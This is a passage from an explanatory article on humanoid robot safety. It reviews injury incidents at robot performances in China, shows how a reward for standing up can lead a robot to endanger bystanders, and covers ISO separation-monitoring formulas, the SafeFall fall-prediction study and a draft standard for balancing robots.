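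Less is known about a humanoid's collapse at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), the robot reportedly lost its remote-control connection, fell onto its back and thrashed while engineers struggled to power it down. The article mentions no injury and doesn't name the robot's manufacturer or say whether a learned policy was controlling it.

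In other cases the robot seems to have done what its operators told it to do:

- In November 2025, a robot under remote control kicked a five-year-old girl at a science museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four teeth. The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance, as City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026) reports.
- In March 2026, a dancing robot in Shaanxi hit a boy in the face with its arm. Handlers pulled it away, but it continued its programmed routine, according to NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026).
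- In the same month, a robot in Linyi struck a boy who had crossed the safety line during a martial-arts routine. 胡 (2026), in *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？*, an article on liability for such injuries, quotes the rental company as saying that the robot could not promptly interrupt a routine once it had received the command.

A robot that performs its kick correctly but hits a child has completed its task and caused a side effect. The robot in the February video had already failed at its task by falling. If Chen is right, the blow was a side effect of a second task, getting up.

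### How a reward for standing up can hurt someone

Suppose that a robot learns to get up in simulation. It chooses an action 50 times a second and earns 1 point for every step it spends standing, minus a penalty for the effort its joints make. The numbers below are invented and cover the ten seconds after a fall:

| Way of getting up | Time until standing | Points for standing | Effort penalty | Total |
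|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, with limbs close to the body | 4 s | 300 | 10 | 290 |
| Quickly, by swinging the legs | 1.5 s | 425 | 60 | 365 |

The robot learns to swing its legs because it gets 75 more points for doing so. Its reward doesn't account for people nearby, just as the earlier reward didn't account for the vase. If somebody is holding the robot down, it may keep swinging its legs because it gets no points for lying still.

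The obvious correction is to subtract $c$ points whenever the robot hits a person. If someone is kneeling beside it, suppose that the quick method has a 30% chance of hitting them and the slow method 5%. The slow method then earns more if

$$(0.30 - 0.05)\,c > 75,$$

or $c > 300$. But this works only if the simulation contains people. If it contains only a robot and a floor, the chance of hitting somebody is always zero, and even a penalty of a million points changes nothing.

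The robot must also detect people while it is working. If its observations are the same whether or not anyone is near, it will get up the same way in both cases. If someone is within reach after a share $q$ of falls, the slow method is then worthwhile only if $0.25\,qc > 75$. With $c = 1{,}000$, $q$ must exceed 30%, so a robot trained mostly in empty rooms would still swing its legs beside a person.

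A useful term for nearby people would have to measure the distance from each of the robot's limbs to the nearest part of a person, how fast that gap is closing, and how hard the limb would hit, as well as whether contact occurred. Speed matters a great deal because a moving limb's energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, grows with the square of its speed. A 3 kg lower leg carries 37.5 joules at 5 m/s but only 1.5 joules at 1 m/s. The term would also have to account for people who move towards the robot, as the man in the February video did when he tried to catch it.

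Such measurements are hard to make in a crowd. Zhou Di, an engineer quoted by 胡, warns that people can easily block a robot's sensors and that automatic avoidance may be unreliable when children suddenly run about. A robot lying face down may also have its cameras pointed at the floor.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories have a way to protect people that doesn't require the robot's policy to know anything about them. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure the distance between a person and the robot, and a safety controller slows or stops the robot as the person approaches. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that also limits contact forces, gives the smallest permissible distance as

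$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Take a wheeled robot moving towards a person at 1 m/s. It needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to brake. The specification assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s if the system doesn't measure their speed. The other values are examples:

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
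| $S_r$ | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot travels while braking | 0.25 m |
| $C$ | How far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.05 m |
| $S_p$ | Total | 1.66 m |

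The robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.66 m away. If it slows down first, people can come closer before it has to stop. At 0.25 m/s, with the same braking strength, the robot stops within 0.125 seconds of starting to brake, and the required distance falls to about 0.75 m.

### Why the rule fits a biped badly

The formula assumes that the danger ends when the robot stops. This is usually true of a robot on wheels, and it was true of the ball in the maze, where braking was a dependable backup policy, but it is not true of a robot that has to balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft standard, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

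Suppose that the robot in the calculation is instead a humanoid 1.3 m tall, and that the safety controller cuts its power. In the worst case it topples stiffly towards the person and takes about a second to reach the floor. The stopping distance $S_s$ is now the length of the robot, 1.3 m. The person has 1.1 seconds to walk closer, so $S_h$ rises to 1.76 m, and the total becomes

$$1.76 + 0.10 + 1.30 + 0.35 = 3.51\ \text{m}.$$

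That is more than twice the distance for the wheeled robot, and it is hard to keep in a shop or corridor. A robot whose knees fold might land closer to where it stood, but one that thrashes on the floor could reach further.

The controller could leave the power on and command the robot to stand still. Standing still depends on the balancing policy, which may be what is failing, and a robot that is pushed may have to step towards someone else to avoid falling. Alternatively, the robot could sit down before the power goes off. If sitting down takes 2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before it finishes, so the robot would have to start early.

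Cutting the power is much safer once the robot is lying on the floor, because it has no further to fall. A designer could therefore add a simple rule, separate from the learned policy, that makes the joints go limp when the torso is on the ground and keeps them limp until an operator confirms that nobody is within reach. This rule would probably have ended the thrashing in both the February and Beijing videos, whatever caused it. It would have to run on the robot itself, since a stop command sent by remote control cannot arrive if the connection has failed. It would also need an exception for a robot that has landed on somebody and has to move to free them.

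A barrier keeps people away from a robot whether or not the robot can stop. Zhou recommends rigid barriers for high-impact movements such as kicks, limits on joint force and range of motion, and an emergency stop button within easy reach. He says many performances leave out the force limits for the sake of the show. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, describes a performance in Chengdu with no physical barrier, where a robot about 1.6 m tall left its planned path and knocked down an elderly spectator.

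Marking off an area is not enough to protect bystanders if the line is too close to the robot or easy to cross. The dancing robot in Shaanxi was inside a cordon when its arm reached the boy, and the boy in Linyi had climbed over the line.

### Predicting a fall and landing more softly

If a robot can't avoid falling, it may still be able to control how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a Unitree G1 a small neural network that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable. When it predicts one, a second policy trained to reduce damage takes over from the normal walking policy.

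To train the predictor, the researchers simulated 81,920 runs in which they disturbed a walking robot with pushes, slips, obstacles, faulty sensor readings and delays. The exact moment when a stumble becomes a fall is hard to identify, so they labelled the first two thirds of each run as safe and only a short period before impact as falling, and left out the part in between. This made the predictor more accurate. The length of the final period also determines how early it reacts:

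| Period labelled as falling | Stable moments wrongly flagged | Average warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

These are the values in the paper's table, although its text assigns the 0.41 seconds to the 0.1-second setting.

The predictor checks the robot 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would mean 108 false alarms an hour, and a single one can send the robot to the floor. Ordinary walking should produce fewer, because the simulated runs were full of disturbances and because false alarms probably come in clusters. The physical robot had none when Meng and colleagues pushed it gently enough for it to recover, but they don't report a test over hours of normal work.

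They compared the protective policy with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response | Peak joint torque | Peak contact force | Contact with head, hands or other protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 613 N·m | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 402 N·m | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damping: let the joints give way slowly | 304 N·m | 3,138 N | 56% |
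| SafeFall | 132 N·m | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

SafeFall's headline results are a 78.4% reduction in joint torque and a 68.3% reduction in contact force compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, which needs no training, the reductions are 57% and 59%. On the physical robot, the largest impulse (force multiplied by time) over a tenth of a second was 22.1% lower than with damping. The paper doesn't report how many falls this figure is based on.

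None of these numbers measures safety for people. The training penalty covers forces on the robot's own body, weighted by how fragile and expensive each part is. Contact with the head or hands has a weight of 1,000, the shoulders or shins 1, and the torso, thighs or elbows 0.5. The policy therefore learns to land on its elbows and torso, and to twist and extend its arms as it falls. It observes only the robot's tilt and rotation and the positions and movements of its joints, with no camera images, so it can't detect a child standing where the elbow comes down.

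A softer landing might happen to reduce an injury, and handlers who trust the robot to fall without breaking may be less tempted to catch it. The warning comes too late for a bystander to get out of the way. If a person needs a quarter of a second to react, a 0.41-second warning leaves 0.16 seconds to move, enough time to cover about 26 cm at walking speed.

The robot could use that time better if it knew where people were. A designer could add people to the simulation, give contact with them a higher weight than contact with the robot's head, and include their positions in the policy's observations. The robot might then learn to fall away from them, though Meng and colleagues did not test this. Their policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it would not help much on stairs, where a fall can do the most damage. It leaves the robot on the ground, so the robot still needs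 a safe way to get up.

### The standard for robots that must balance

Existing rules for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address the hazards of industrial robots that balance actively, according to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards organisation. The resulting project, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Robotics — Part 1* (2025). ISO has since listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means that consultation has begun but the standard has not yet been published for manufacturers to follow.

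The draft would not have applied to the performances described here. It covers only workplaces that are closed to the public or where public access is restricted, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel only an operator controls. For robots outside industry, ISO refers to other standards such as ISO 13482. A second part of the new standard, on installing and using balancing robots in industry, is to follow.

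Local authorities in Beijing are trying out a different approach for commercial shows. According to 胡, the scheme puts a safety officer at each performance and uses electronic fences at fixed venues to keep the robot within its area. Such a fence might have stopped the Chengdu robot from walking into the crowd, but it would not have kept the boy in Linyi from climbing in.
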